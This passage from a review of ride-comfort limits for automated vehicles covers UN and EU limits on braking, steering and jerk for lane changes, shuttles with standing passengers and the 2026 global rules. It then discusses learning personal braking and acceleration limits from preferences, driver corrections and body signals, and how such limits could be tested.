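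Another limit protects people in the next lane. Before an ordinary lane change, the system has to check that a vehicle approaching from behind would not need to brake harder than 3 m/s². The same value appears in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, for lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator. The approaching vehicle must be at least this far back:

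*S* = (*v*<sub>r</sub> − *v*)*t*<sub>B</sub> + (*v*<sub>r</sub> − *v*)²/(2*a*) + *vt*<sub>G</sub>

Here *v* is the speed of the car changing lanes and *v*<sub>r</sub> is the speed of the approaching vehicle. The formula assumes that the approaching driver starts braking after *t*<sub>B</sub> = 0.4 s, brakes at *a* = 3 m/s² and ends up following at a time gap of *t*<sub>G</sub> = 1 s.

For a car at 100 km/h and another approaching from behind at 130 km/h, the distance is about 43 m. It would be about 62 m with braking of 1.13 m/s², the upper limit of "So-so" for backward pushes on the moving platform. The regulation therefore lets an automated car subject the people behind it to braking that the platform's participants would have called "Terrible".

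UN Regulation No. 157 allows an automated car's lane change to make the vehicle behind brake at up to 3.7 m/s², higher than the usual limit, when the car is trying to reach a safe stopping place, for example because its driver hasn't responded. Getting a car without an attentive driver out of traffic matters more than the discomfort of the people behind.

### Keeping the driver in control

Under UN Regulation No. 79, an assisted lane change may add at most 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration to any produced by a bend in the road. The driver must hold the steering wheel and be able to override the system with a force of no more than 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg. UN Regulation No. 157 sets the same 1 m/s² only as a target.

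The value is almost identical to the 0.98 m/s² at which sideways pushes on the platform stopped being rated "So-so". The match is a coincidence, because regulators adopted their figure about five years before de Winkel and colleagues published theirs. Still, a lane change within the limit should be fairly gentle on a straight road. If the sideways acceleration follows a single sine wave peaking at 1 m/s², moving 3.5 m takes about 4.7 s and the peak jerk is only 1.3 m/s³.

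UN Regulation No. 79 also limits sideways jerk to 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. This average is the change in sideways acceleration during that time, divided by 0.5 s. On a straight road, a car that keeps its sideways acceleration within 1 m/s² in either direction can change it by at most 2 m/s². Its average jerk can't exceed 4 m/s³, however abruptly it moves, so the jerk limit has no effect.

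For lane-keeping assistance, *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 11270, 2014) sets the same jerk limit and a maximum sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². The jerk limit has some effect here, but it still allows the car's sideways acceleration to jump instantly from 0 to 2.5 m/s².

ISO 11270 is a voluntary technical standard, and its stated reason for its limits is that the driver should be able to use the system safely in all situations. A driver can correct a steering error only if it is small and slow enough. The standard also limits how much the system can slow the car while steering. If the deceleration exceeds 1 m/s², the car's speed may fall by no more than 5 m/s (18 km/h). ISO has marked the standard for revision.

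The same numbers appear in UN Regulation No. 171, a 2024 text on systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. It limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² for cars and vans and 2.5 m/s² for buses and lorries, and jerk to 5 m/s³, again averaged over half a second. Speeding up and braking must normally remain "manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic", but the regulation sets no numerical limit for this requirement.

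The regulation leaves drivers some choice over following distance. A car maker can comply by telling the driver when the chosen setting is below 2 s. A driver who likes short gaps can keep that setting even if passengers dislike it.

None of this shows what passengers find comfortable. De Winkel and colleagues similarly criticized ISO 22179, a standard for adaptive cruise control that also works in stop-and-go traffic, because it gives no empirical basis for its values. A limit chosen so that drivers can cope may be sound for that purpose, but an engineer who wants to know how many passengers will object still has to ask them.

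### The dispute over 4 m/s²

Between 2019 and 2021, regulators argued over whether to let assisted steering take bends faster. The European electric-vehicle association AVERE wanted to raise the limit on sideways acceleration in UN Regulation No. 79 from 3 to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019), the higher limit would have applied to cars, and possibly vans, in temperatures above 4 °C without heavy rain. AVERE supported its proposals with videos, simulations, data from cars on the road and a driving demonstration organised by Tesla.

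In February 2020, AVERE proposed a more cautious version. The limit would have been 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h, falling steadily to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, according to a second GlobalAutoRegs entry. The European Commission, the UK, South Korea and the car makers' organisation OICA supported the proposal, while Denmark, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands had concerns. The Dutch expert said the problems one manufacturer had reported were caused by its own design choices, not the regulation.

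The Netherlands opposed a revised proposal a year later because it could lead to overreliance and mode confusion, in which drivers misunderstand what the system is doing or what they still have to do. A car that steers through almost every bend could encourage both problems, since drivers would rarely have to help. But a low limit is also risky because the system may stop steering adequately mid-bend. France, the UK and the European Commission supported the revised proposal, while Germany suggested further discussion. AVERE withdrew it in autumn 2021.

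The reports give reasons for the Dutch opposition but not for all of the other countries' concerns. Neither Dutch reason was about whether passengers would enjoy the faster cornering. The outcome therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that 3 m/s² is comfortable and 4 m/s² is not.

The limits allow different speeds through the same bend. If a car's sideways acceleration may not exceed *a*, its greatest speed through a bend of radius *r* is *v* = √(*ar*). For a level bend with a radius of 50 m, the limits give these speeds:

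| Sideways acceleration | Where the value comes from | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 m/s² | Upper limit of "So-so" on the moving platform | 25 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | UN limit for assisted steering in cars | 44 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | AVERE's proposal | 51 km/h |

A quarter-turn would take about 11 s at 25 km/h and 6.4 s at 44 km/h. The slower car would probably annoy the drivers behind it, and might annoy its passengers too.

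The evidence for the lower speed is also weak, because the 0.98 m/s² border applies to a push that lasts less than 0.8 s and reverses direction halfway through. A passenger in the bend would lean the same way for about 11 s. Some people may mind a long, steady lean less than a short push, and others may tire of bracing against it. 25 km/h is therefore an unproven comfort limit for the bend, and 44 km/h is not a comfort limit.

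### Passengers who are standing

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles such as shuttles on a fixed route, sets the clearest limits for passengers. Vehicles meant to carry standing or unbelted people may not exceed a horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s² or a jerk of 5 m/s³. These limits apply where there are no specific traffic rules, and a vehicle may exceed them when safety requires it, as in an emergency.

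The acceleration limit combines braking and cornering:

√(*a*<sub>longitudinal</sub>² + *a*<sub>lateral</sub>²) ≤ 2.4 m/s²

Under a combined limit of 2.4 m/s², a shuttle cornering at 1.8 m/s² can brake at no more than about 1.6 m/s². A combined limit makes sense for someone holding a strap, who has to resist both movements at once. Separate limits of 2.4 m/s² for cornering and braking would allow a combined acceleration of about 3.4 m/s².

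The clause gives no source for either value, and Hirshfeld's streetcar experiment suggests that both are high. On average, only people holding a vertical pole could withstand an acceleration of more than 2.4 m/s², and nobody stayed balanced at a jerk of 3 m/s³ or more.

So a shuttle could obey the regulation and still make many standing passengers stumble. But Hirshfeld counted even a moved foot as a loss of balance, and most such stumbles don't end in a fall. The limit may prevent most injuries without preventing stumbles, though his results can't show whether it does.

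The regulation also accounts for standing passengers when another vehicle cuts in. Suppose a shuttle is closing on that vehicle at 50 km/h. If everyone on board is belted in, the shuttle must be able to avoid a crash when the vehicles are at least 1.41 s from colliding at their current speeds. With standing or unbelted passengers, the minimum is 3.05 s, because the calculation assumes braking of 2.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². A cut-in that leaves less time may therefore end in a crash that harder braking could have prevented.

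When the shuttle brakes for pedestrians or cyclists, the calculation assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², even with passengers standing. Regulators evidently accepted a greater risk of falls on board to avoid hitting someone outside. Even the gentler emergency braking is abrupt, since the calculation allows 0.12 s to reach 2.4 m/s², a jerk of 20 m/s³, or four times the normal limit.

When the vehicle has to stop because of a fault or because it has reached conditions it can't handle, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure. The clause doesn't set a lower maximum for standing passengers, even though a planned stop of this kind can be much less urgent than avoiding a pedestrian.

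In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h, but left the limits for standing passengers unchanged.

### The global rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They come in two parts because countries belong to different international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement, and a companion technical regulation is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each of those members must decide whether to bring all or part of the companion regulation into its own law.

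UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will fail if more than one-fifth of them object. Otherwise, it can take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would probably take effect in about a month, which is sooner than the notice allows.

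Unlike the older rules, with their tables of time gaps, the new rules require a manufacturer to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and keep monitoring vehicles on the road. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative describes the drafts as relying more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

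This approach could still discourage harsh braking. A manufacturer would struggle to argue that a car is safe if it often stops so sharply that others run into the back of it, or that a shuttle is safe if its passengers keep falling over. But braking that is merely unpleasant would not weaken the safety argument. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the required standard as at least that of "a competent and careful human driver". Such a driver is probably gentle most of the time, though a passenger could find even careful driving uncomfortable.

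National rules may set more specific numbers. China's representative said the country's own regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. Regulators are still working on guidance for interpreting the global rules and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Should regulators limit discomfort?

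A binding comfort limit would help people who have little choice of vehicle, such as those who depend on the only shuttle in town and can't switch companies, as a robotaxi customer could, if they dislike how it brakes. It would also protect people who might otherwise stop riding and no longer be counted in the company's ratings.

Competition may be another reason for a shared limit. If customers compare arrival times more readily than jolts, each company gains by braking a little later and cornering a little faster. No company would want to be the first to slow down, even if all passengers preferred gentler cars. A shared limit would remove that problem, but this argument needs evidence that companies compete in this way.

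The main objection to setting a limit is that nobody knows the right number. A limit of 1.23 m/s², taken from the moving platform, would have prohibited braking that people in Horn and colleagues' real-car study found comfortable. Regulators could choose a higher value to avoid this, but it might do little for the passengers who most need a limit.

A comfort limit can also make driving less safe, as it did in Rothenhäusler and colleagues' traffic simulation. An exception for emergencies would help, but the software would have to recognise the emergency in time. A car that starts by braking gently may need to brake much harder a second later.

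Mistakes in a regulation are slow to correct. AVERE spent two years trying to get a change of 1 m/s² and then gave up. A company that finds that its cars brake too gently at a certain junction can change the software much sooner, unless the law forbids it.

The case for a legal limit is much stronger for standing passengers than for belted ones. Standing passengers can fall and be injured, and on a crowded shuttle they may have nowhere to sit. For belted passengers, it would be more sensible to require manufacturers to measure and publish how hard their vehicles brake and corner in ordinary traffic. Customers and researchers could then compare vehicles without regulators having to guess what everyone will accept.

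### Testing a regulatory limit

To justify the 2.4 m/s² limit, regulators would need to show that keeping below it prevents harm. They could randomly assign two legal limits to similar shuttles on the same routes, then compare falls and injuries. Comparing gentle and hard stops on the same vehicles would be less fair, because hard stops happen more often in crowded or dangerous places, where people may also be more likely to fall.

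Such a test would have to be very large. Suppose one standing passenger falls in every 100,000 passenger trips, and regulators want to know whether a lower limit would halve that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 4.7 million passenger trips at each limit. They could expect about 47 falls at the higher limit and half as many at the lower one.

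Stumbles are more common than falls, so a study that counted them could produce a result sooner. If one trip in 1,000 included a stumble, about 47,000 trips at each limit would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. Cameras or pressure sensors in the floor could record the stumbles. Researchers would first have to check that the movements that cause more stumbles also cause more falls.

Rear-end collisions require a similar comparison, but it should count every type of crash. With a lower braking limit, fewer cars might hit automated vehicles from behind, but more automated vehicles might hit what is in front of them. Counting only the rear impacts would make almost any reduction in braking seem safer.

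A regulatory limit also needs a measurement that two laboratories can repeat. The EU jerk limit for standing passengers doesn't specify an averaging time, so the result can depend on which one a laboratory uses. If a shuttle's acceleration rises by 2 m/s² in 0.1 s and then stays constant, its jerk during the rise is 20 m/s³, four times the limit. Averaged over half a second, as in the UN rules for assisted steering, the jerk is 4 m/s³, which is within the limit. A usable limit would specify the filter and the sensor's position in the vehicle, and several laboratories would check that they get the same result from the same ride.

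Data from vehicles in service could then show whether the limit works outside a trial. For traffic scenarios, the EU regulation already lets manufacturers depart from its assumptions, such as those about braking and reaction times, but only if data from vehicles on the road support their choices. Regulators could apply the same principle to the limits for standing passengers.

They would need better records to do so. The EU regulation requires the automated driving system to log events such as collisions and the start of emergency manoeuvres. A passenger's fall during ordinary braking isn't on the list. For each logged event, the system must store details such as the time, place and reason, but it doesn't have to store acceleration. A review of falls would need the acceleration before each fall and the number of people standing at the time.

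The new global rules require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences. In May 2026 the UK proposed that manufacturers should also report critical incidents under UN Regulation No. 157, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). If these reports leave out falls that happen without a crash, a shuttle with a harsh ride could look safe.

Regulators should also decide in advance what result would make them change the limits. The EU regulation suggests an overall target of no more than one death in ten million hours of operation. Regulators could set a target for falls in the same form, based on how often passengers fall on ordinary buses on similar routes. If automated shuttles had more falls than those buses while staying within the limits of 2.4 m/s² and 5 m/s³, regulators would have good reason to lower one or both.

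## Limits learned from the individual passenger

Regulations and population limits apply equally to all passengers. With personal limits, two people taking the same trip in the same model of car might experience different braking. The car needs a way to represent such a limit and evidence from which to learn it.

### Five numbers for each passenger

*Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Bae, Moon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Occupant's Preference Metric, a format made up of five maximum values: acceleration when speeding up, deceleration when braking, sideways acceleration, forward-and-back jerk, and sideways jerk. The car plans the fastest trip that stays within all five. The researchers tried three sets of values.

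| Profile | Speeding up (m/s²) | Braking (m/s²) | Sideways (m/s²) | Jerk, both directions (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, in simulation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Dynamic, in simulation | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Normal, on the road | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The cautious car took 274 s to complete the simulated route and the dynamic car took 145 s, so a passenger wrongly given the cautious profile could lose more than two minutes.

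The third profile controlled a converted Kia Ray on a 1.3 km road course. The car was slow to follow its own speed plan and entered turns slightly too fast. In one turn its sideways acceleration reached 1.93 m/s², above the limit of 1.5. The sensor was too noisy to measure jerk, so nobody knows whether the car kept to its jerk limits. An engineer would have to set a passenger's limits a little low to allow for such overshoots.

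Bae and colleagues based these numbers on earlier research, not on passengers' choices, and assumed that passengers would select their own range. Few people could say whether they want a sideways acceleration limit of 0.9 or 3.5 m/s², so a personal limit has to be found some other way before the metric can use it.

One way to set the five numbers is to record how the passenger drives and copy it. The data are easy to collect, but many people want a gentler ride than their own driving, and some passengers don't drive at all. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues add in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) that researchers usually check how closely the software copies a driver, not whether the driver likes the result.

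### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning avoids this problem because the passenger only has to say which of two rides was better. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe a common version. The software lists each ride's features, φ, such as its length and hardest braking. Each feature has a weight, and the list of weights, *w*, represents what this passenger cares about. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the ride a score. The chance that the passenger prefers ride A to ride B is:

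*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·(φ<sub>A</sub> − φ<sub>B</sub>)))

If the scores are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 95% if A scores three points higher. The formula therefore allows for people who sometimes choose the ride they usually like less.

Suppose ride A takes 20 minutes and brakes at up to 1.5 m/s², while ride B takes 18 minutes and brakes at up to 2.5 m/s². A is 2 minutes longer and its peak braking is 1 m/s² lower. The car considers two kinds of passenger equally likely:

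| Possible passenger | Weight per minute | Weight per m/s² of braking | Score of A minus score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Dislikes braking | −0.25 | −2.0 | +1.5 | 82% |

The passenger chooses A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this person dislikes braking rises from 50% to:

(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 82%

If the passenger chooses A again in a second, identical comparison, the probability rises to 95%. If they choose B instead, it falls back to 50%.

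Real software tracks many more possibilities. Bıyık and Sadigh's program keeps 1,000 sets of weights and updates them after the passenger's answers. It then looks for pairs of rides where it can't yet predict which one the passenger will prefer, because those answers will rule out the most possibilities. Finding each pair takes time, so the program prepares ten at once. The passenger waits less but may have to answer more questions.

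The software can learn a passenger's preferences only in terms of the features it is given. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) lists seven for driving, including speed, lane position and distance to other cars, but not acceleration or jerk. A passenger who hated hard braking could answer hundreds of questions without the program identifying braking as the reason for their choices. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues used a neural network to learn an extra feature from each user's choices, which improved predictions of those choices. However, an engineer would find it harder to turn such a feature into a limit in m/s².

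Even a weight for braking is not a limit. The passenger in the example who dislikes braking would accept eight extra minutes to reduce peak braking by 1 m/s², whether from 5 to 4 or from 1.5 to 0.5. To find a limit, the car also has to ask whether each ride was comfortable. Suppose the chance that this passenger reports discomfort at a peak braking of *a* is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−3(*a* − 2.5)))

A passenger might, for example, object to half of all stops at 2.5 m/s² and to one in ten at about 1.8 m/s². If the car maker accepts complaints about one stop in ten, this passenger's limit is about 1.8 m/s².

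Collecting enough answers from one passenger could take a long time. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that a comparison provides only one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If each of the five numbers in the Occupant's Preference Metric could take 16 values, finding the right combination would require at least 20 comparisons, and 20 comparisons could take up to 40 rides. Inconsistent answers would increase the number of comparisons needed, though knowing what most passengers like would reduce it.

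### Systems tested only in simulation

Mo and colleagues combined preference learning with a model of motion sickness. They invented three passengers. Alice cares only about speed, while Bob also dislikes acceleration and feeling sick. Zoey likes speed until her symptoms reach 1 on the 10-point Misery Scale, and then she hates the ride. The researchers tested each passenger at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness, which gave nine cases.

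In each case, the software learned from 256 simulated motorway drives of up to a minute, then drove four new trips. The passenger's average "emotion" score was better than with equal weights in seven of the nine cases, but the gains were less consistent across individual trips. In two of Alice's three cases, only one of the four trips improved, but by enough to raise the average.

The most revealing failure occurred with Zoey at high susceptibility. On one trip her symptoms stayed above her threshold for nearly 8 s, and her average score over the four trips fell from 0.7 to −33. The software weighed sickness against speed, so it could allow a little more sickness for a faster trip. A passenger with a sharp threshold needs a limit that the car may not exceed, even to make the trip faster.

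The software also couldn't always identify what a passenger disliked, because strong acceleration is unpleasant in itself and also causes sickness. Versions that ignored either acceleration or sickness each scored best in four cases, while the full version scored best in only one. Real passengers would be harder to learn from, because the simulation supplied its passengers' emotions and susceptibility directly, and 256 one-minute drives add up to more than four hours.

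*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained software to imitate individual drivers and to follow spoken-style requests such as "I'm tired". Thirty people drove through 20 traffic situations in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Ten evaluators then compared recordings of four of these drivers with the software's imitations and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier system. Two of the four drivers had not been in the training data, so the software could imitate new people to some extent.

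The evaluators judged how closely the driving resembled a person's, not how comfortable it was. Even when the instructions were to drive conservatively, acceleration averaged 5.3 m/s², far higher than any used in the moving-platform experiment. A car could match a person's driving in a stationary simulator and still be very uncomfortable on the road.

*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the driving style with a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). The system learned how to respond to the slider from pairs of driving examples, which were ranked by a rule rather than by passengers. The rule used speed, throttle, distance to the nearest vehicle and position in the lane to determine which example was more aggressive. In the MetaDrive simulator, the system safely completed an average of 92% of each route.

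The slider lets people easily ask for a different style, but the same setting can seem aggressive on one road and mild on another. Liu and colleagues give the example of a value that makes the car accelerate fully from a standstill but turn slowly at a junction. A passenger might have to keep adjusting the slider, as with the driving profiles some cars already offer.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues built the profiles of Bae and colleagues into their simulated cars as limits. The software exceeded the aggressive profile in more than a quarter of its driving steps without the limits, but almost never with them. Software can therefore stay within five personal limits more reliably than the converted Kia did, at least in simulation.

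However, the software used most of the range its limits allowed. Under the aggressive profile, it accelerated or braked harder than the normal profile allows about 74% of the time. A personal limit of 1.8 m/s² could likewise lead to many stops at almost 1.8 m/s². The software also needs to be designed to favor driving more gently than the limit when there is time.

### A driving function that learned from 43 people

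Schwager and colleagues had 29 men and 14 women drive with their system and then judge the result. All were from one organisation and regularly used driver assistance. Seventeen were 30 or younger and nine were over 50. They sat in a moving simulator that reproduced a winding 4.5 km rural road with a small village. Most of the road had a speed limit of 80 or 100 km/h.

The baseline was a copy of a production system that controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver. It uses map data to slow down for bends and for lower speed limits, and never exceeds the legal limit. Drivers could press a pedal or change the set speed at any time, but the system did not carry these changes over to the next drive.

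The adaptive version stored the driver's speed corrections for later drives. For pedal presses, it first extended the change backwards along the road, by up to 3 s of driving, because people react late. It then averaged the driver's speed with its own, because people tend to overcorrect, and smoothed the result. If the system drove a bend at 70 km/h and the driver sped up to 80, it would aim for about 75 on the next drive. If the driver chose 80 again, it would aim for about 77.5 on the one after. The system adopted changes to the set speed in full.

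After two practice drives, participants made three drives with the baseline and three with the adaptive system. They could intervene in the first two drives of each set but not in the third, so that they experienced the system's final behaviour before rating it.

| Result | Baseline | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds driven (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
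| Share of time with any intervention active | 55% | 23% |
| Share of time with a pedal intervention | 22% | 12% |
| Share of time with a new set speed | 40% | 12% |

Forty people were more satisfied with the adaptive system's speeds, and three preferred the baseline's. In general satisfaction, 34 people favored the adaptive system, six favored the baseline, and three rated them equally. These differences were statistically significant.

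The improvement in speed ratings is large, but the experiment can't show that it came from personalisation. Participants always tried the adaptive system second, because it needed their earlier interventions, and by then they knew the road better. They also knew that the systems adjusted to them in some way. Most importantly, the comparison did not include a better fixed system. If nearly everyone wanted to accelerate sooner at the end of the village, a single change for all drivers would have pleased them too.

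Part of the improvement may also come from speeding. The baseline never exceeded the legal limit, while the adaptive system could learn to exceed it from the driver. A personal comfort limit would have to stay within the law, even if that made some people less satisfied.

Several participants preferred the adaptive system's speeds but still gave the baseline a better overall rating. Their main complaint was the lack of explanation for the adaptive system's behavior, for example when it drove faster or slower than the displayed set speed. The system also learned from accidental pedal presses, and participants found it irritating to undo the effects. Schwager and colleagues suggest learning only from changes that a driver makes repeatedly in the same place.

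These participants were drivers with pedals and a view of the road, whereas a robotaxi passenger has no pedals. The participants also rated satisfaction rather than bodily comfort. The results support learning from corrections in cars that people supervise, but they don't establish a personal limit for braking or jerk.

A different simulator study found no difference in comfort between a standard automated car and a personalised one, according to the review *Designing The Drive* (2025). Participants tried both, and average comfort was 4.6 for the standard car and 5 for the personalised one.

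### Ratings, choices and corrections

In a car without pedals, the software can't learn from a passenger's pedal use, so it has to rely on other information, such as the passenger's answers to questions. A short question after a hard stop is more useful for setting a braking limit than a rating of the whole trip. But passengers will soon ignore the question if the car asks it after every stop.

Asking passengers to choose between whole rides is impractical, because they rarely take the same trip twice in a row. A car could instead ask which of two stops within a trip felt better. The passenger would have to remember both, and traffic might make one more alarming regardless of how hard the car braked.

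An automated car can learn from a person's corrections without asking them questions. Schwager and colleagues cite their earlier road research, in which drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied. But people tended to intervene consistently only in particular places, such as a few bends on their commute, so a single correction is weak evidence of how someone wants every bend driven.

### When the body disagrees with the passenger

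Bodily signals could provide feedback throughout a ride, but heart recordings were of little use in the Dutch campus rides. Karjanto and colleagues found that heart rate explained only 2.3% of the variation in the students' discomfort ratings. A measure of heart rate variability, which describes how the time between beats changes, explained 11.2%, and neither result was statistically significant. The students reported much more discomfort in the assertive ride than in the gentle one, but their average heart rate was not significantly higher (131 beats a minute compared with 127, p = 0.14).

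The recordings may not have been very accurate. The students' heart rates averaged about 107 beats per minute before the rides, which is high for healthy young people sitting still. Better sensors might reveal a stronger relationship, but a car maker would first have to show that they do.

Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, which can be a sign of alertness or stress. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity* cites earlier work that found skin conductance to be the best indicator of passenger comfort. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, skin conductance was higher when an automated car stopped unexpectedly than when people expected the stop, but heart rate did not differ significantly between the two stops.

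Skin conductance may be useful for detecting when a passenger is surprised. But people also sweat when the cabin is hot or when they receive exciting news, so this signal alone isn't enough to establish that the car braked too hard.

A passenger can also dislike a ride without becoming more aroused. *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies* describes 38 volunteers riding in a vehicle that sometimes drove itself and sometimes had a human driver. Brain-wave recordings indicated less positive feelings during the automated rides but no difference in arousal. If that is right, a car that measured only arousal would not detect that passengers liked its driving less.

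Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, used consumer wristbands and measurements of pupil size and body movement to look for signs of discomfort in 40 people aged 25 to 84. In the simulator, the car approached a slower truck at 100 km/h and began braking only 9 m behind it, a time gap of about 0.3 s. Signals that reveal discomfort in such an extreme situation might not reveal mild annoyance at an ordinary red light.

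*Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used light sensors on the head to measure changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Ten people aged 18 to 29 watched simulated emergencies and pressed a button when they felt at risk. The researchers trained a separate model for each person. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates for risky and non-risky moments, was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

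A model with 77% accuracy would produce many false alarms in ordinary traffic. If a passenger feels at risk 5% of the time, and the model is equally accurate whether or not they feel at risk, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. The signal also arrives too late for sudden dangers.

Zhang and colleagues used the alarms to switch the simulated car to a simpler, safer driving program while its software was learning. They report a more comfortable ride, but they measured comfort as lower jerk and did not ask the participants. Brain imaging may help researchers study perceived risk, but it is not yet a practical way to learn a passenger's braking limit.

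### What a personal limit could improve

The argument for personal limits is that people differ greatly, for example in their reactions to jerk and their preferred time gaps. Accurate personal limits would be higher for most people than a limit that satisfies 95% of passengers, and lower for a few. Most passengers would therefore save time rather than gain comfort, while the sensitive few would be more comfortable without slowing everyone else down. The main risk is that the car overestimates someone's tolerance, in which case personalisation will make their ride worse.

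### New riders and changing minds

The car has no data on a new rider, so it makes sense to start from the population's preferences and adjust as the rider gives answers. Suppose riders' comfortable time gaps average 1.7 s, with a standard deviation of 0.7 s, and a single answer has a typical error of 0.5 s. If a new rider first asks for 2.6 s, the best estimate of that rider's comfortable gap is about 2.3 s, because part of the difference from the average may be error. After four answers that average 2.6 s, the estimate rises to about 2.5 s.

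Learning limits from each passenger works well for people near the average but less well for the most sensitive passengers, who need the largest adjustment. They may have a bad first ride and never ride again. A car could ask new riders whether they get carsick or have pain when a car brakes, and start with a lower limit if they do.

Variation with mood and trip purpose is harder to handle. Someone may want braking below 1.5 m/s² on a Sunday outing but accept 2.5 m/s² on the way to the airport. The average, 2.0 m/s², would be wrong both times. The car could ask the purpose of the trip or accept requests like those in *Drive My Way*, but learning a separate limit for each purpose leaves less data for each one.

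Preferences can also change with experience, as passengers get used to a car or have a frightening ride. Mo and colleagues assume they don't, though they suggest giving older answers less weight. That helps only if new answers are informative. If a car always stays below the current limit, its passenger's answers can't show that they now tolerate more, and if the car also lowers the limit after every complaint, it will gradually become very slow.

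To avoid this, the car would sometimes have to brake slightly harder than the limit and ask the passenger how it felt. Passengers should be able to refuse such tests. A button for a brisker ride would be a gentler solution, since only people who want one would experience it.

Privacy is a serious objection to some ways of learning a passenger's limits, but a much weaker one to others. In the simulator study in *Designing The Drive*, most participants were willing to share real-time driving data, but only 40% agreed to share their history of phone use. Heart and brain recordings could reveal even more, and a very low braking limit might itself suggest an illness or injury. The car would need only the five numbers, so a passenger's phone could store them and send nothing about how the passenger arrived at them.

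### Testing a personal limit

A personal limit should first predict how its passenger will react to new rides. Researchers could learn it from one set of trips and test it on later trips along different roads. Testing it on a few randomly held-back stops from the same trips would be too easy, because the weather, traffic and passenger's mood would be similar.

Predictions of an individual passenger's reactions should be compared with those from a model of the average passenger. If the average model is just as accurate for that person, collecting their data has no benefit.

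Researchers should then measure the same people again after several weeks, without showing them their earlier answers. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of thresholds and *s* is the standard deviation between people, the typical error from reusing someone's old threshold is:

*s*√(2(1 − *r*))

If the average and spread of thresholds stay the same, reusing a passenger's old threshold is more accurate than giving everyone the average only when the correlation between old and new thresholds is above 0.5. For time gaps with a standard deviation of 0.7 s, giving everyone the average produces an error of 0.7 s. Reusing the old threshold produces an error of 0.44 s if the correlation is 0.8, but 0.77 s if it is 0.4. Moving the old threshold towards the average, as for a new rider, reduces the error in both cases.

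Good predictions don't guarantee a better ride, so the final test should be a blinded crossover. Each passenger would ride with their personal limit and with a good population limit, in random order. Neither the passenger nor the person asking the questions would know which limit was in use. The dashboard must not mention personalisation, since people may rate a ride more highly if they think it was tailored to them.

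A third ride should use another passenger's personal limit. If passengers like that ride as much as the one using their own limit, the improvement comes from something all the personal limits share, such as faster acceleration. This comparison would have answered the main question that Schwager and colleagues' experiment left open.

The researchers should record how long each trip takes, how much discomfort the passenger feels during it, and which ride the passenger would choose again. A personal limit could succeed by making trips faster without adding discomfort, or by reducing discomfort without making trips much slower. Counting only complaints would favour whichever car drove more gently.

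If 60% of passengers truly preferred their personal limit to the population limit, the study would need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With 43 people, it would have that chance only if about 71% or more of passengers preferred their personal limit.

A sample of 194 people would still include only about ten whose thresholds fall below a population limit set to satisfy 95% of passengers. These sensitive passengers have the most comfort to gain, so this test, like a test of a population limit, needs to include extra people from this group and report their results separately.

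## Whose comfort should count when interests conflict

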